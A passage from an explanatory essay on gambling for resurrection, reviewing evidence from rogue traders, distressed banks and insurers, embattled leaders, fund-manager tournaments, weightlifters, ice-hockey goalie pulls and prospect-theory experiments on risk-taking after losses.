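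Stated reasons are less reliable. Leeson refused to help the British inquiry, which could not determine his motives, so the best account of them is the book he published after the collapse. Most of the German leaders' reasons come from memoirs they wrote after losing the war, when each had a reputation to defend. Investigators also face limits. Société Générale's inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left the bank, or ask his assistant about the suspected collusion, because of the criminal investigation.

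A bet's outcome depends partly on luck, so a single case can't establish the odds and is only weak evidence of whether the average return was poor.

Case histories also overrepresent failures, because successful gambles rarely come to light. Nobody at Barings noticed when Leeson won back his losses in July 1993, and nobody at Société Générale uncovered Kerviel's bets of €30 billion while he was closing them at a profit. If either man had stopped then, he might never have been caught.

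A made-up example shows how misleading case histories can be. Suppose 1,000 traders each hide a loss of £10 million and then make a bet that wins it back with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses another £60 million. On average the bet loses £4 million. About 800 traders win back their losses and quietly close their accounts, while the other 200 are £70 million down and become the subject of inquiries. Someone who reads only these inquiries will conclude that the bet always fails and costs £60 million, 15 times its true average loss.

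The inquiries also leave out people who never gambled. A trader who reports a £10 million loss on the day it happens may lose his job, but he won't be the subject of a 350-page report like the British inquiry's on Barings. Traders who confess after years of gambling do occasionally become the subject of a case history. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader in the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, hid losses for more than a decade before he admitted to them in 1995. Collecting more scandals won't show what share of people in trouble gamble, or how often the gamble works, because that requires a list of everyone who got into trouble, whatever they did next.

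## Statistics on banks, insurers and leaders in distress

American banks must file financial reports every quarter, so economists can list every bank that got into trouble, including those that never made the news, and see what each did next. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) does this with data on 15,915 banks from 1985–1994 and 8,131 from 2005–2014. Each period includes a wave of bank failures. Moral hazard here means the temptation to take risks when someone else bears the losses.

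### Which banks counted as distressed

The study combines two measures. One is equity as a percentage of assets. The other is the Z-score, which gives the number of standard deviations by which earnings would have to fall to use up the bank's equity:

Z = (average return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

The averages and the standard deviation come from four quarters of reports. A bank counted as distressed in a quarter if it was in the lowest tenth of the period's sample on both measures. In the first period, that meant equity below 6.03% of assets and a Z-score below 17.8. About 4% of the quarterly observations met both conditions in the first period and 3% in the second.

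These banks were 21 percentage points more likely than comparable banks to fail within three years in the first period and 23 points more likely in the second, when the average for all banks was about 2%. But most of them survived, and their equity still averaged 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. The typical distressed bank was therefore closer to the example bank with assets of 105 than to the insolvent one with 90. The owners of such a bank gamble only if its franchise is worth little to them.

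### What distressed banks did next

Ben-David and colleagues compared each distressed bank's following year with that of other banks in the same quarter, allowing for differences such as size, location and local economic conditions. The table uses estimates from their 2019 presentation, which differ slightly from those in the 2020 paper and apply outside the worst crisis years.

| Change over the next year, compared with other banks | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014 |
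|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | +0.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Loans | −8.7% | −7.8% |
| Deposits | −9.2% | −9.3% |
| Interest rate paid on deposits | −2.6% | −2.7% |
| Common stock | +1.7% | +2.7% |
| Employees | −7.0% | −5.6% |

Distressed banks were losing about 7% of their equity every quarter, so their equity ratio would have fallen if they had done nothing. They cut dividends by about 25% and raised new equity, mostly from parent companies. Their deposit rates fell by only about 2.6%, so a bank that would otherwise have paid 5% paid about 4.87%. (The paper's text gives the fall as 0.026%, but the variable is the change in the logarithm of the rate.) The fall still matters because a bank that wanted to gamble with insured deposits would have raised its rates to attract more of them.

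Part of the fall in loans is a lack of growth. Loans at the average bank grew by about 7% a year in the first period, so the typical distressed bank's loans probably shrank by only about 2%.

Measured risk fell as well. The Z-score of distressed banks more than doubled within a year, and their earnings became steadier. In the first period, the share of their loans that borrowers were repaying on schedule rose by half a percentage point. In the second period, their risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily, fell by about 7% of assets. Lending to the banks' own executives also fell, which is evidence against widespread looting of the kind Akerlof and Romer described.

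Banks were less cautious during the financial crisis. From 2009 to 2011, distressed banks raised their equity ratios by about 0.8 percentage points if they received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the federal rescue that began in 2008, and by only about 0.3 if they did not.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the average distressed bank does not gamble for resurrection. They revised the online entry for the 2019 version in December 2025, and its abstract still gives the same conclusion. However, their sample contains commercial banks, not the thrifts whose behaviour gave rise to the theory. Thrifts could have lent recklessly in the 1980s even if commercial banks were cautious.

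### What an average can hide

If one distressed bank in ten expands its loans by 30% and the other nine cut theirs by 12%, the average change is a fall of 7.8%, which is what the study found for the second period. The few banks that gambled could still cause most of the losses to the insurance fund. Ben-David and colleagues say that some distressed banks probably did take more risk. They also say that the study measures a net effect, so the temptation to gamble may have made banks less cautious than they would have been without it.

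Gamblers might also drop out of the data by failing before the year is over. The researchers checked this by looking only one quarter ahead, when fewer banks have had time to fail, and got similar results. They also looked separately at banks that later failed, which generally shrank more than the survivors did. In the first period, though, these banks paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks, which could be a sign of gambling or of trying to keep depositors who were leaving.

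### Life insurers after the financial crisis

Kirti (2018), in *When gambling for resurrection is too risky*, studied 50 large American life insurers and classed 24 of them as hit hard by the crisis. These were insurers whose parent company issued new shares between 2008 and 2010, or whose parent's dividend growth or change in equity ratio was in the worst tenth at any point in those years. Kirti then compared how the two groups' investments changed after the crisis began in mid-2007.

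The insurers that were hit hard bought bonds yielding about 0.3 percentage points less, relative to the other insurers. A lower yield usually means a safer bond. Life insurers are also exposed to interest rates because they promise payments decades ahead, and when rates fall, the value of these promises grows by more than the value of the insurers' bonds. On average, about 40% of this exposure had no matching investment, and the hard-hit insurers reduced this unmatched share by 8 percentage points relative to the others.

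Capital requirements do not seem to fully explain this caution. An insurer with less capital has to hold safer assets to meet its requirement, but the requirement depends on broad categories of credit rating, and bonds in the same category can have quite different yields. During the crisis, hard-hit insurers accounted for a smaller share of purchases of the higher-yielding bonds within each category, which did not help them meet the requirement. Kirti also thinks informal pressure from officials is an unlikely cause, since each state regulates its own insurers and there was no single authority to apply it.

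Kirti's preferred explanation is franchise value. An insurer that failed would lose future business, because few people would buy a pension or life insurance from a company linked to a failed one. An insurer close to failure might also have to sell long-term assets at a bad time, and its managers would lose control of the firm. These are plausible reasons for caution, but Kirti infers franchise value mainly by ruling out regulation and does not measure it directly.

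The classification may also favour the result. Issuing shares is a cautious step, so the group includes insurers that had already chosen to protect themselves. The insurers that were hit hard had also bought more mortgage-backed securities than the others in 2005, so they may simply have been returning to normal. Kirti, whose study appeared in a journal in 2024, found that 25 large banks that were hit hard also held back, compared with 29 others.

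### Evidence that some weak banks gamble

A bank can gamble without taking on new borrowers by keeping a failing one in business. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 96, and a borrower who owes it 10 can no longer pay. If the bank closes the borrower's business, it recovers 4 and loses 6, which makes it insolvent. If it lends the borrower another 1 to cover the interest, it can keep reporting the loan at full value and stay open. The bank gets its money back if the borrower recovers, and loses more if not.

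Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that in the 1990s, Japanese banks with capital near the legal minimum were especially likely to lend more to firms in poor condition. Such lending fits the first two conditions of the four-part test and probably the third. It also makes a bank look safer than it is, because the loan appears healthy and the bank does not report the loss.

Ben-David and colleagues review evidence on American and Italian banks. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that listed American banks tended to hold riskier assets after their share prices slumped, but their study did not directly compare distressed banks with others. A study of Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply found that about a third recovered, and that these had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. This suggests that continuing to lend to those borrowers was a poor bet, though perhaps only the stronger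 banks were able to stop.

Esade's *Risky business* describes how Luca Del Viva and three co-authors studied the 22 largest American banks that went through the first official stress tests. They used share returns from 1980 to 2014 to measure how closely each bank's shares resembled a lottery ticket, with frequent small losses and an occasional very large gain. The resemblance increased after the TARP rescue. The researchers conclude that the rescue encouraged banks to take this kind of risk because it limited what shareholders could lose.

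A bank's shares can become more like lottery tickets without any change in what the bank owns. If a bank has assets of 100 and owes 90, a gain of 10 on the assets doubles its equity. If it owes 98, the same gain multiplies its equity by six. In both cases, a loss of 10 or more wipes out the equity. The losses of 2008 left many banks with less equity, so their shares would have become more lottery-like even if their managers had taken no new risks.

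The other evidence on rescued banks is mixed. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks with TARP money improved their Z-scores and steadied their earnings more than other distressed banks did, but that their loan quality got worse. Taking more risk after a rescue would also differ from gambling for resurrection, because the bank would be responding to a rescue that had already made failure less likely.

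### Why most distressed banks were cautious

Formal restrictions by regulators are unlikely to explain most of the distressed banks' caution. A 1991 law required American regulators to restrict banks whose capital fell too low, and distressed banks rebuilt their capital more than 50% faster immediately after it passed, but that difference had disappeared by the second period. Excluding the banks that the law directly restricted also made little difference to the results. Informal pressure is harder to rule out, because regulators in both periods could order a bank to stop paying dividends.

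Kirti cites research by Gilje, who found that oil and gas companies, which have no bank supervisors, drilled fewer risky exploratory wells after the value of their reserves fell. If firms in other industries also become cautious, supervision cannot be the whole explanation for banks' caution. However, at least one study of ordinary companies found that distressed firms took more risk.

Fear of losing their jobs could lead managers to take less risk or more. A chief executive usually loses the job when a firm goes bankrupt, which is a reason to avoid risk early on. If failure is already likely, the same fear becomes a reason to gamble, as it did for the manager of the example bank. Ownership might matter too, because shareholders with many other investments have less to fear from one bank's failure than a manager who owns much of the bank. But Ben-David and colleagues found little difference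 between publicly traded banks and private ones, which their managers more often control.

The third possibility is that the banks only looked cautious. The Z-score is especially open to this objection because the study selects banks partly for having a low one. Suppose a bank with equity of 5% of assets earns 0.2% in each of three quarters and then loses 1%. Its Z-score is about 8. If it earns 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1% over the next year and its equity ratio stays at 5%, its Z-score rises to about 89. The bank may hold the same loans as before, but the bad quarter is no longer part of the calculation. The researchers tested whether a similar return to normal could explain the changes in loans, deposits and equity and found that it did not, but the test they describe does not cover the Z-score.

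They argue that hidden risk is unlikely because it would have to escape several measures at once and fool the people who do business with the bank. But insured depositors have little reason to look, and Barings' reports showed no sign of Leeson's positions. The second year after a bank became distressed provides better evidence, because reckless loans from the first year should have started to go bad by then. Most of the risk measures continued to improve that year. This is reasonable evidence against a general pattern of hidden gambling, though a bank that keeps lending to failing borrowers could conceal its losses for longer than two years.

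### Leaders who fear punishment

No balance sheet shows how close a leader is to failure, so political scientists estimate it from what happened to earlier leaders. Goemans argued that losing a war is most dangerous for leaders of regimes between democracy and dictatorship. They are likely to face exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat, whereas dictators can often use repression to stay in power and democratic leaders usually only lose office. A heavier defeat would therefore leave leaders of these mixed regimes little worse off, and he found that they tended to keep fighting longer when they were losing.

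Chiozza and Goemans later distinguished leaders who were likely to lose office by regular means, such as an election, from those at risk of a coup or revolt. Leaders who feared being removed by force were more likely to start an international conflict, but those who expected to leave by regular means were not. An ordinary loss of office therefore does not seem to be enough to make leaders reckless, which is a problem for models that assume leaders care only about staying in office.

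A war can protect a leader without being won, so the link between coups and conflict does not necessarily reflect gambling. For example, the leader can send disloyal army units to the front or attack rebels based across the border. To separate these motives from gambling, researchers would need to know whether threatened leaders also choose riskier ways of fighting, and whether those choices have worse average results for their countries.

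## Statistics on trailing fund managers and athletes

A tournament incentive is a reward that depends on rank among competitors. A bank fails when its assets fall below the fixed value of its debts, but a competitor for rank has to beat a rival's score, and the rival can react. Contests are easier to study than wars because everyone's position is public during the contest. In some sports, the risk that each competitor chooses next is also public.

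### One prize and two competitors

Suppose two fund managers compete for a prize that goes to whoever has the higher return at the end of the year. With a few months left, one leads by 6 percentage points. Each can hold cash, which adds nothing, or make a bet of their own that adds nothing on average but has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the trailing manager's chance of winning.

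| | Leader holds cash | Leader bets |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing manager holds cash | 0% | 27% |
| Trailing manager bets | 27% | 34% |

The trailing manager does better by betting, and the leader does better by holding cash, whatever the other does. As with a pass mark, the trailing manager would also accept a bet that loses 2 points on average, because it still wins the prize 21% of the time.

Copying the rival is even better for the leader than holding cash. If the trailing manager buys oil shares and the leader buys the same shares in the same proportion, their returns move together and the lead stays at 6 points. The trailing manager therefore needs a bet that the leader does not share. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) makes this point about market-wide risk, which a leading fund can easily match.

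Chen and colleagues also show that a third competitor changes the leader's choice. If the leader is 1 point ahead of two rivals who both bet, the leader wins 29% of the time by holding cash, since both rivals have to fall short, and 36% of the time by betting too. With a 10-point lead, holding cash wins 71% of the time and betting wins 63%. In their model, everyone therefore starts with as much risk as possible, and only a leader with a large enough lead ever reduces it. The trailing competitors are variance-seeking, but their behavior fails the fourth condition of the four-part test because they already take the maximum risk and can't increase it as failure nears.

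### Fund managers

A mutual fund charges investors a percentage of the money it manages, so the company that runs the fund earns more when new money arrives. Managers' pay also usually rises with the size of the fund. Investors send most of their new money to the funds that did best the year before. In Chen and colleagues' data, new money added nearly 12% to the size of the top 5% of funds over the following year. These inflows are concentrated in the top fifth, so a fund in the middle has more to gain by rising in the rankings than to lose by falling.

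Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, used data on growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992 to estimate how a fund's past returns affected the money investors put in or withdrew. The shape of this relationship gave managers a reason to add or reduce risk, depending on the fund's return so far that year. The study compared funds' shareholdings in September and December and found that risk had changed in line with these incentives.

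Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) used a simpler test in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*. They compared the volatility of returns in the earlier and later parts of each year for 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead. Because the test compares the two groups, the result would be the same whether the losers added risk or the winners reduced it.

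Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found the effect in monthly returns but not in daily ones. A standard deviation estimated from six monthly returns is typically wrong by about 30%, compared with about 6% for the 125 daily returns in the same half-year. That imprecision would blur a real effect but wouldn't create a false one, and Busse traced the difference to a bias. If a fund's return on one day tends to have the same sign as its return the day before, daily movements build up over a month instead of partly cancelling. A correlation of 0.1 between one day and the next makes a fund look about 10% more volatile in monthly returns than in daily ones. If that correlation changes differently for winners and losers during the year, monthly data will show a change in risk that no manager chose.

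Chen and colleagues used daily data on a much larger sample of 58,419 yearly records of American share funds from 1999 to 2022. They ranked each fund against others of the same style at the end of June. Compared with funds in the middle, the top fifth reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points in the second half of the year, and the bottom fifth reduced theirs by 0.34 points. Both changes are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%.

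Most of the leaders' reduction in volatility came from funds with very large leads. The next table gives the change in volatility, in percentage points, compared with funds in the middle.

| Position among similar funds | Ranked at the start of July | Ranked at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | +0.01 | −1.14 |
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.27 |

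This fits their model, in which leaders play safe only when their lead is large, though a smaller lead is enough when less time remains. They therefore attribute the older result to leaders becoming cautious, whereas Brown and colleagues attributed it to losers becoming reckless. But the fall in risk among the funds at the bottom does not fit their model, and it suggests another explanation for part of the pattern. Funds that take unusual risks early in the year are likely to end up near the top or the bottom, so if they then return to their normal habits, risk will appear to fall in both places. Chen and colleagues reply that risk falls more steeply with distance among leaders than among losers, which a simple return to normal would not produce.

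They suggest that managers at the bottom may be afraid of losing their jobs. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, had already tested that idea on 18,924 yearly fund records from 1980 to 2003. They measured risk from the shares a fund held, because returns also reflect market changes outside the manager's control. They expected the reward for a top rank to matter more in rising markets, when investors have plenty of new money to invest. They expected managers to worry more about their jobs in falling markets, when companies close weak funds and few others are hiring.

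The results matched. In rising markets, mid-year losers increased risk more than winners did, and in falling markets they increased it less. The difference grew as the market moved further in either direction. A study that combines good and bad years could therefore find no effect even if managers respond strongly to incentives in both. But market returns are only a rough stand-in for job security.

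Kempf and colleagues mention gambling for resurrection directly. They accept that extremely bad results might tempt a manager to try it, but think the temptation is strong only for someone who ignores future job prospects. A manager dismissed after a poor year may find other work, while one who has lost most of the clients' money probably will not. For a manager who cares about finding another job, the second condition of the four-part test therefore fails, because a further loss still reduces the chance of being hired.

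Two other studies do not settle the dispute. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports a U-shaped pattern, in which managers far behind and managers far ahead are both more likely to increase risk relative to their peers. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite at both ends. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, low performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but that they no longer did so afterwards, as new money became less concentrated on the best funds. This could explain why Chen and colleagues, with data mostly from after 2000, found no gambling among low performers, but not why Busse found none between 1985 and 1995.

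### Weightlifters

Researchers have to infer a fund manager's intentions from returns or holdings, but a weightlifter declares the weight before each attempt. Each competitor has three attempts at the snatch, in which the bar goes overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which takes two movements. The final score is the sum of the best successful lift of each kind, and only the top three competitors win medals.

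For *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) collected the declared weights and results of 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. An extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so declaring a heavier weight is riskier. An athlete's rank often changes by several places during a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day.

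| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight declared, compared with first place |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Declared weights peak at sixth place, and beyond about 17th place athletes declare no more than they would in first. The largest differences are between first and second and between third and fourth. Incentives change most there, since a leader cannot move up and an athlete in fourth has no medal to lose. The estimates in the table do not account for luck on earlier attempts, which affects both rank and the next declaration. Methods that account for it put the peak effect of rank at 1.8 kg or more, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

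The weight athletes declare depends on the gaps between them as well as their ranks. Athletes declared 1.2 kg more when only the rival just ahead was close than when the rivals just ahead and just behind were both close. They declared 1.2 kg less when only the rival just behind was close. Each of these one-sided situations accounts for only about one attempt in twenty.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that an athlete is at least 10 percentage points more likely to lift a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which they attribute to pressure on the leaders. Adding 1.8 kg lowers a sixth-placed athlete's chance of success by about 2 percentage points, but the odds are still better than when leading, so part of the risk-taking may be a sensible response to better odds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the odds keep improving further down the ranking while declared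 weights fall after sixth place.

The third condition of the four-part test is also uncertain here. If a failed lift counts as zero, an extra kilogram lowers the average result. For example, 150 kg with a 55% chance of success averages 82.5 kg, and 151 kg with a 53.8% chance averages 81.2 kg. But an athlete who has already lifted 145 kg keeps that score after a failure, so declaring 151 kg adds an average of 3.2 kg to the score, compared with 2.8 kg for declaring 150 kg. That athlete would have reason to be bold even if only the average score mattered.

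In some sports, trailing competitors do not take more risk. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that began a two-stage contest from unequal positions and found no support for the prediction that trailing teams take more risk because they have nothing to lose.

### Withdrawing the goalkeeper

A losing ice-hockey team can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving its goal empty. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* describes an attempt in 1931, when the Boston Bruins were losing 1–0 to the Montreal Canadiens with a minute left. The attempt failed, but coaches have used the move ever since.

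According to CXO Advisory, withdrawing the goalkeeper less than doubles a team's chance of scoring and nearly quadruples the opponent's. If each team normally scores in 1% of ten-second periods, and withdrawing the goalkeeper raises this to 1.9% for the trailing team and 3.9% for its opponent, then over the last minute the trailing team's chance of scoring the next goal rises from about 6% to 10%, while the opponent's rises from about 6% to 20%. The move is gambling for resurrection because it raises the team's chance of scoring but makes the average score worse, and losing by two goals is hardly worse than losing by one.

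In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used backward induction, as in the deadline example, to work out when a losing hockey team should withdraw its goalkeeper. Working in steps of ten seconds, they calculated that a team one goal behind should do so with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left. Teams in the National Hockey League (NHL) were waiting until less than two minutes were left, and often only one, according to a press release carried by Newswise.

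The exact time depends on the model's simplifications. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account* adds the zone of the rink to the calculation, because the original model ignores where the puck is. Scoring rates could also differ over six minutes without a goalkeeper, since teams have mostly tried it for one or two. But the gap between one minute and six is wide, and coaches have since moved towards the model's advice, according to iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*.

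According to Benefits Canada's *Pulling the Goalie and Investment Decisions*, Asness and Brown think coaches wait too long to pull the goalkeeper because they worry about their reputations, not because they misunderstand the game. Losing in an unusual way damages a coach's reputation more than losing in the usual way. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper with six minutes left and loses 5–1 will have to explain the decision, while one who waits and loses 2–1 will not. The team gambles too little because its coach has a reputation to protect, even though the team itself has almost nothing more to lose.

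### How far behind

In the two-manager contest, the trailing manager's bet wins 27% of the time from 6 points behind, 16% from 10 points behind and 2% from 20 points behind. Holding cash never wins, so a manager with nothing else at stake should bet from any distance. If betting also brings a risk of dismissal that the manager considers as bad as losing 5% of the prize, the manager bets from 6 or 10 points behind but holds cash from 20. Even a small penalty is enough to make those furthest behind cautious, because they have little to gain.

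Weightlifters take the most risk when they are a few places behind the leaders, and those with no real chance of a medal take little extra risk. In Chen and colleagues' study, losing funds also reduced risk more when they were further behind, although the U-shaped result for fund managers contradicts this. Being further behind has the opposite effect in the goalkeeper model, which treats a heavy defeat as no worse than a narrow one. A team more than one goal behind should withdraw its goalkeeper even earlier, because it needs more time to score.

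Brown and colleagues compared everyone who was behind with everyone who was ahead. The group that was behind included both people just short of the line and people who had given up, so its average can hide the gambling, as with the distressed banks. Testing the fourth condition of the four-part test, that risk grows as failure nears, therefore requires measuring distance from the line, and the condition may hold only while the line is still within reach.

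## Experiments on people who are losing

A fund manager who is behind may still win a prize, and the owners of a failing bank have a limit on how much they can lose. Field data therefore rarely show whether being behind is enough on its own to make people gamble. In an experiment, the researcher can remove both the prize and the limit. If people who must bear all of any further loss still take bad bets, those incentives can't be the explanation.

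### Sure losses and risky ones

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between imaginary bets. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a family's monthly income at the time, to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The gamble averages a gain of 3,200 in the first choice and a loss of 3,200 in the second. Most people therefore picked the option with the worse average both times, avoiding risk when they stood to gain and taking it when they stood to lose. Researchers have since given similar choices to language models.

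Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people value gains and losses from a reference point, rather than their total wealth. Their 1992 revision of the theory gives the value function this form:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. The exponent makes each further unit matter less than the one before, so a loss of 100 has a value of −129 and a loss of 200 a value of −238. A person who is 100 behind would accept a coin flip that either cancels the loss or doubles it, because the flip's average value is −119, which is better than −129. The person would still accept if losing the flip left them 219 behind, even though the flip would then lose 9.50 on average and they would bear the whole loss themselves.

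The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. In the 1992 version, an 80% chance counts as about 61% for a gain and 67% for a loss. The sure gain of 3,000 is then worth 1,148 and the gamble 898, while for losses the sure option is worth −2,583 and the gamble −2,225. The theory overweights small probabilities, which reverses the pattern when a loss is unlikely. In the 1979 study, 70% preferred a 0.2% chance of losing 3,000 to a 0.1% chance of losing 6,000. So the theory predicts risk-seeking mainly when a loss is likely, as it is for an agent about to fail.

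Another pair of choices isolates the effect of the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but 84% of the first group took the sure amount, while 69% of the second gambled.

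Ruggeri et al. (2020) repeated 17 of the original 20 choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Sixteen of those choices had produced a clear majority in 1979, and 15 of them produced a clear majority in the same direction in the pooled data, though the effects were usually smaller. The reversal between sure gains and sure losses appeared in every country, and so did the effect of the starting point. Reversals at low probabilities were weaker. When people chose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, the reversal appeared in only 16% of countries, because people were nearly indifferent between the two options, whether they were gains or losses.

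Individuals often depart from these group patterns. Ruggeri et al. compared each person's answers on 13 pairs of choices, and the most common result was five pairs that only prospect theory could explain. It is therefore not unusual for a person to refuse to gamble when losing.

### Losses that have already happened

Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose between losses that had not happened yet, but a failing agent has usually lost something already. Its next choice depends on whether it still counts that loss.

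Richard Thaler's theory of mental accounting is that people sort money into separate accounts and judge each one on its own. Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, describe the best-known example, a 1981 experiment in which people imagined arriving at a theatre to see a play. They were less willing to pay 10 dollars for a ticket if they had already bought one and lost it than if they had lost a 10-dollar bill. Both losses are worth 10 dollars, but people count only the lost ticket as part of what they spend on the play.

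Thaler and Eric Johnson applied this idea to gambling in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). After winning 30 dollars, 70% of people accepted a coin flip to win or lose 9 dollars. After losing 30 dollars, only 40% accepted it. But after the same loss, 60% preferred a one-in-three chance of winning back the 30 dollars to a sure 10. Thaler and Johnson called the willingness to gamble after a win the house-money effect, and the preference for a chance to recover the whole loss the break-even effect.

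If people were simply risk-seeking in losses, we would expect them to gamble in both of the choices that follow a loss. The value function shows why. In the table, the person either still counts the loss of 30 and measures every outcome from where they started, or writes it off and starts again from zero.

| Choice after losing 30 | Value if the loss still counts | Value if it is written off |
|---|---|---|
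| Flip to win or lose 9 | −44.7 | −4.3 |
| Refuse the flip | −44.9 | 0 |
| One-in-three chance of 30 | −29.9 | 6.6 |
| Sure 10 | −31.4 | 7.6 |

A person who still counts the loss should take both gambles, and one who has written it off should take neither. The majority refused the coin flip but took the chance of winning 30, so neither rule fits them. They behaved as if they counted the loss only when the bet could recover it. Decision weights don't change the ranking in either column.

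A loss therefore makes most people more cautious unless the next bet can bring them back to where they started. The weightlifters similarly took extra risk only while a medal was within reach. However, the gamble for 30 had the same average payoff as the sure 10, and a 60% majority is modest. Li and Feldman included the three choices, with minor changes, in a replication of 17 mental-accounting problems, each answered by about 500 Americans. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025) reports support for 11 problems, mixed results for 3 and no support for 3. These totals cover many kinds of problem, so they are not evidence for the break-even effect in particular.

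### Paper losses and realised losses

Other experiments had conflicting results on whether a loss makes people take more or less risk. In *The Realization Effect* (2016), the economist Alex Imas proposed that the effect depends on whether the person has already paid the loss. He gave participants 8 dollars and let them stake up to 2 dollars in each of four rounds on a lottery that paid seven times the stake with probability 1/6. After the third round, some participants handed over what they had lost. The others were only told how much they had lost, and paid at the end. Participants who had paid their losses staked less in the fourth round, and those who still owed them staked more.

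Both groups had lost under the same rules and faced the same lottery, so an explanation based on payoffs predicts no difference between them. Imas suggests that paying a loss closes the mental account, while an unpaid loss leaves it open, so the person can still hope to close it at zero. One win on a 2-dollar stake gains 12 dollars, more than anyone could have lost by then.

The lottery returned an average of 1.17 dollars for each dollar staked, so staking more was not a bad bet. The experiment shows that an open loss increases risk-taking, but not that it makes people accept a lower average return. *Closing a Mental Account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2021) replicated the result and found a similar effect after gains. Both effects disappeared when the lottery did not offer a small chance of a large win. That fits the break-even explanation for losses, since a large win can recover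 everything at once, but it fits the effect after gains less well.

### Large stakes

The experiments above involved imaginary money or a few dollars. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) studied 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of a television game. The contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, each holding a different prize. In each round the contestant opens some of the others, revealing which prizes remain, and a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's briefcase.

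A Dutch contestant named Frank refused €75,000 when the remaining prizes averaged about €102,000. He then opened the briefcase containing €500,000, and the average fell to about €2,500. He refused the next offers of €2,400 and €3,500. When only the €10 and €10,000 prizes were left, he refused €6,000, about €1,000 more than their average, and won €10.

Frank's last gamble is best explained by a reference point that had not caught up with his bad luck. Someone who still expected a large prize would see both €6,000 and €10,000 as heavy losses, and would think the difference between them worth a risk. The payoff does not explain the gamble, because his losses were not capped and he had no threshold to reach. Nor was it a strict case of the break-even effect, because no remaining prize could have returned him to €75,000.

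Post and colleagues found that contestants overall became less averse to risk after very bad or very good luck. Because television contestants may perform for an audience, the researchers also ran the game with students, for prizes thousands of times smaller. The students chose in much the same way. Their choices depended more on how the stakes compared with what they had expected at the start than on the absolute amounts.

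### Escalation of commitment

Research on escalation of commitment began with Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial manager. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive research funds, and the other half read that someone else had made the choice. The students then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly, and decided how much of a further 20 million dollars to give it.

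Students who had made a choice that failed gave the division about 13 million dollars on average, while the other three groups averaged between 8 and 10 million. Staw proposed that people who are responsible for a failure invest more to justify themselves. The design applies the newcomer test that separates escalation from gambling for resurrection, because some students inherited a failing choice and faced the same decision without having caused the problem. They gave little more than students whose division had succeeded. But no student faced dismissal or any other threshold, and the new money was not an especially risky bet, so the experiment is about commitment to an earlier choice rather than risk-taking.

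Later attempts to find the effect gave mixed results. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, tested decisions about advertising and product design with 365 people and found little sign of it in seven comparisons. One difficulty is that giving a struggling division more money can be sensible if it lacks money. The related sunk-cost effect, in which time or money already spent influences a decision it should not affect, also varies with which of the two people have spent. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, retested a 2001 finding that the effect is weaker for time than for money.

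### Real losses and experienced people

Researchers can rarely take money from participants, so they usually give them a sum first and let them lose part of it. A participant who thinks only about the final payment then faces no loss. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, fitted the full version of prospect theory to the choices of students playing for real money and found that a majority behaved as if only the final payment mattered. Prospect theory did better when participants had earned the money they could lose. Some real-money experiments have also found that most people avoid risk when a large loss is likely, the opposite of the 1979 result.

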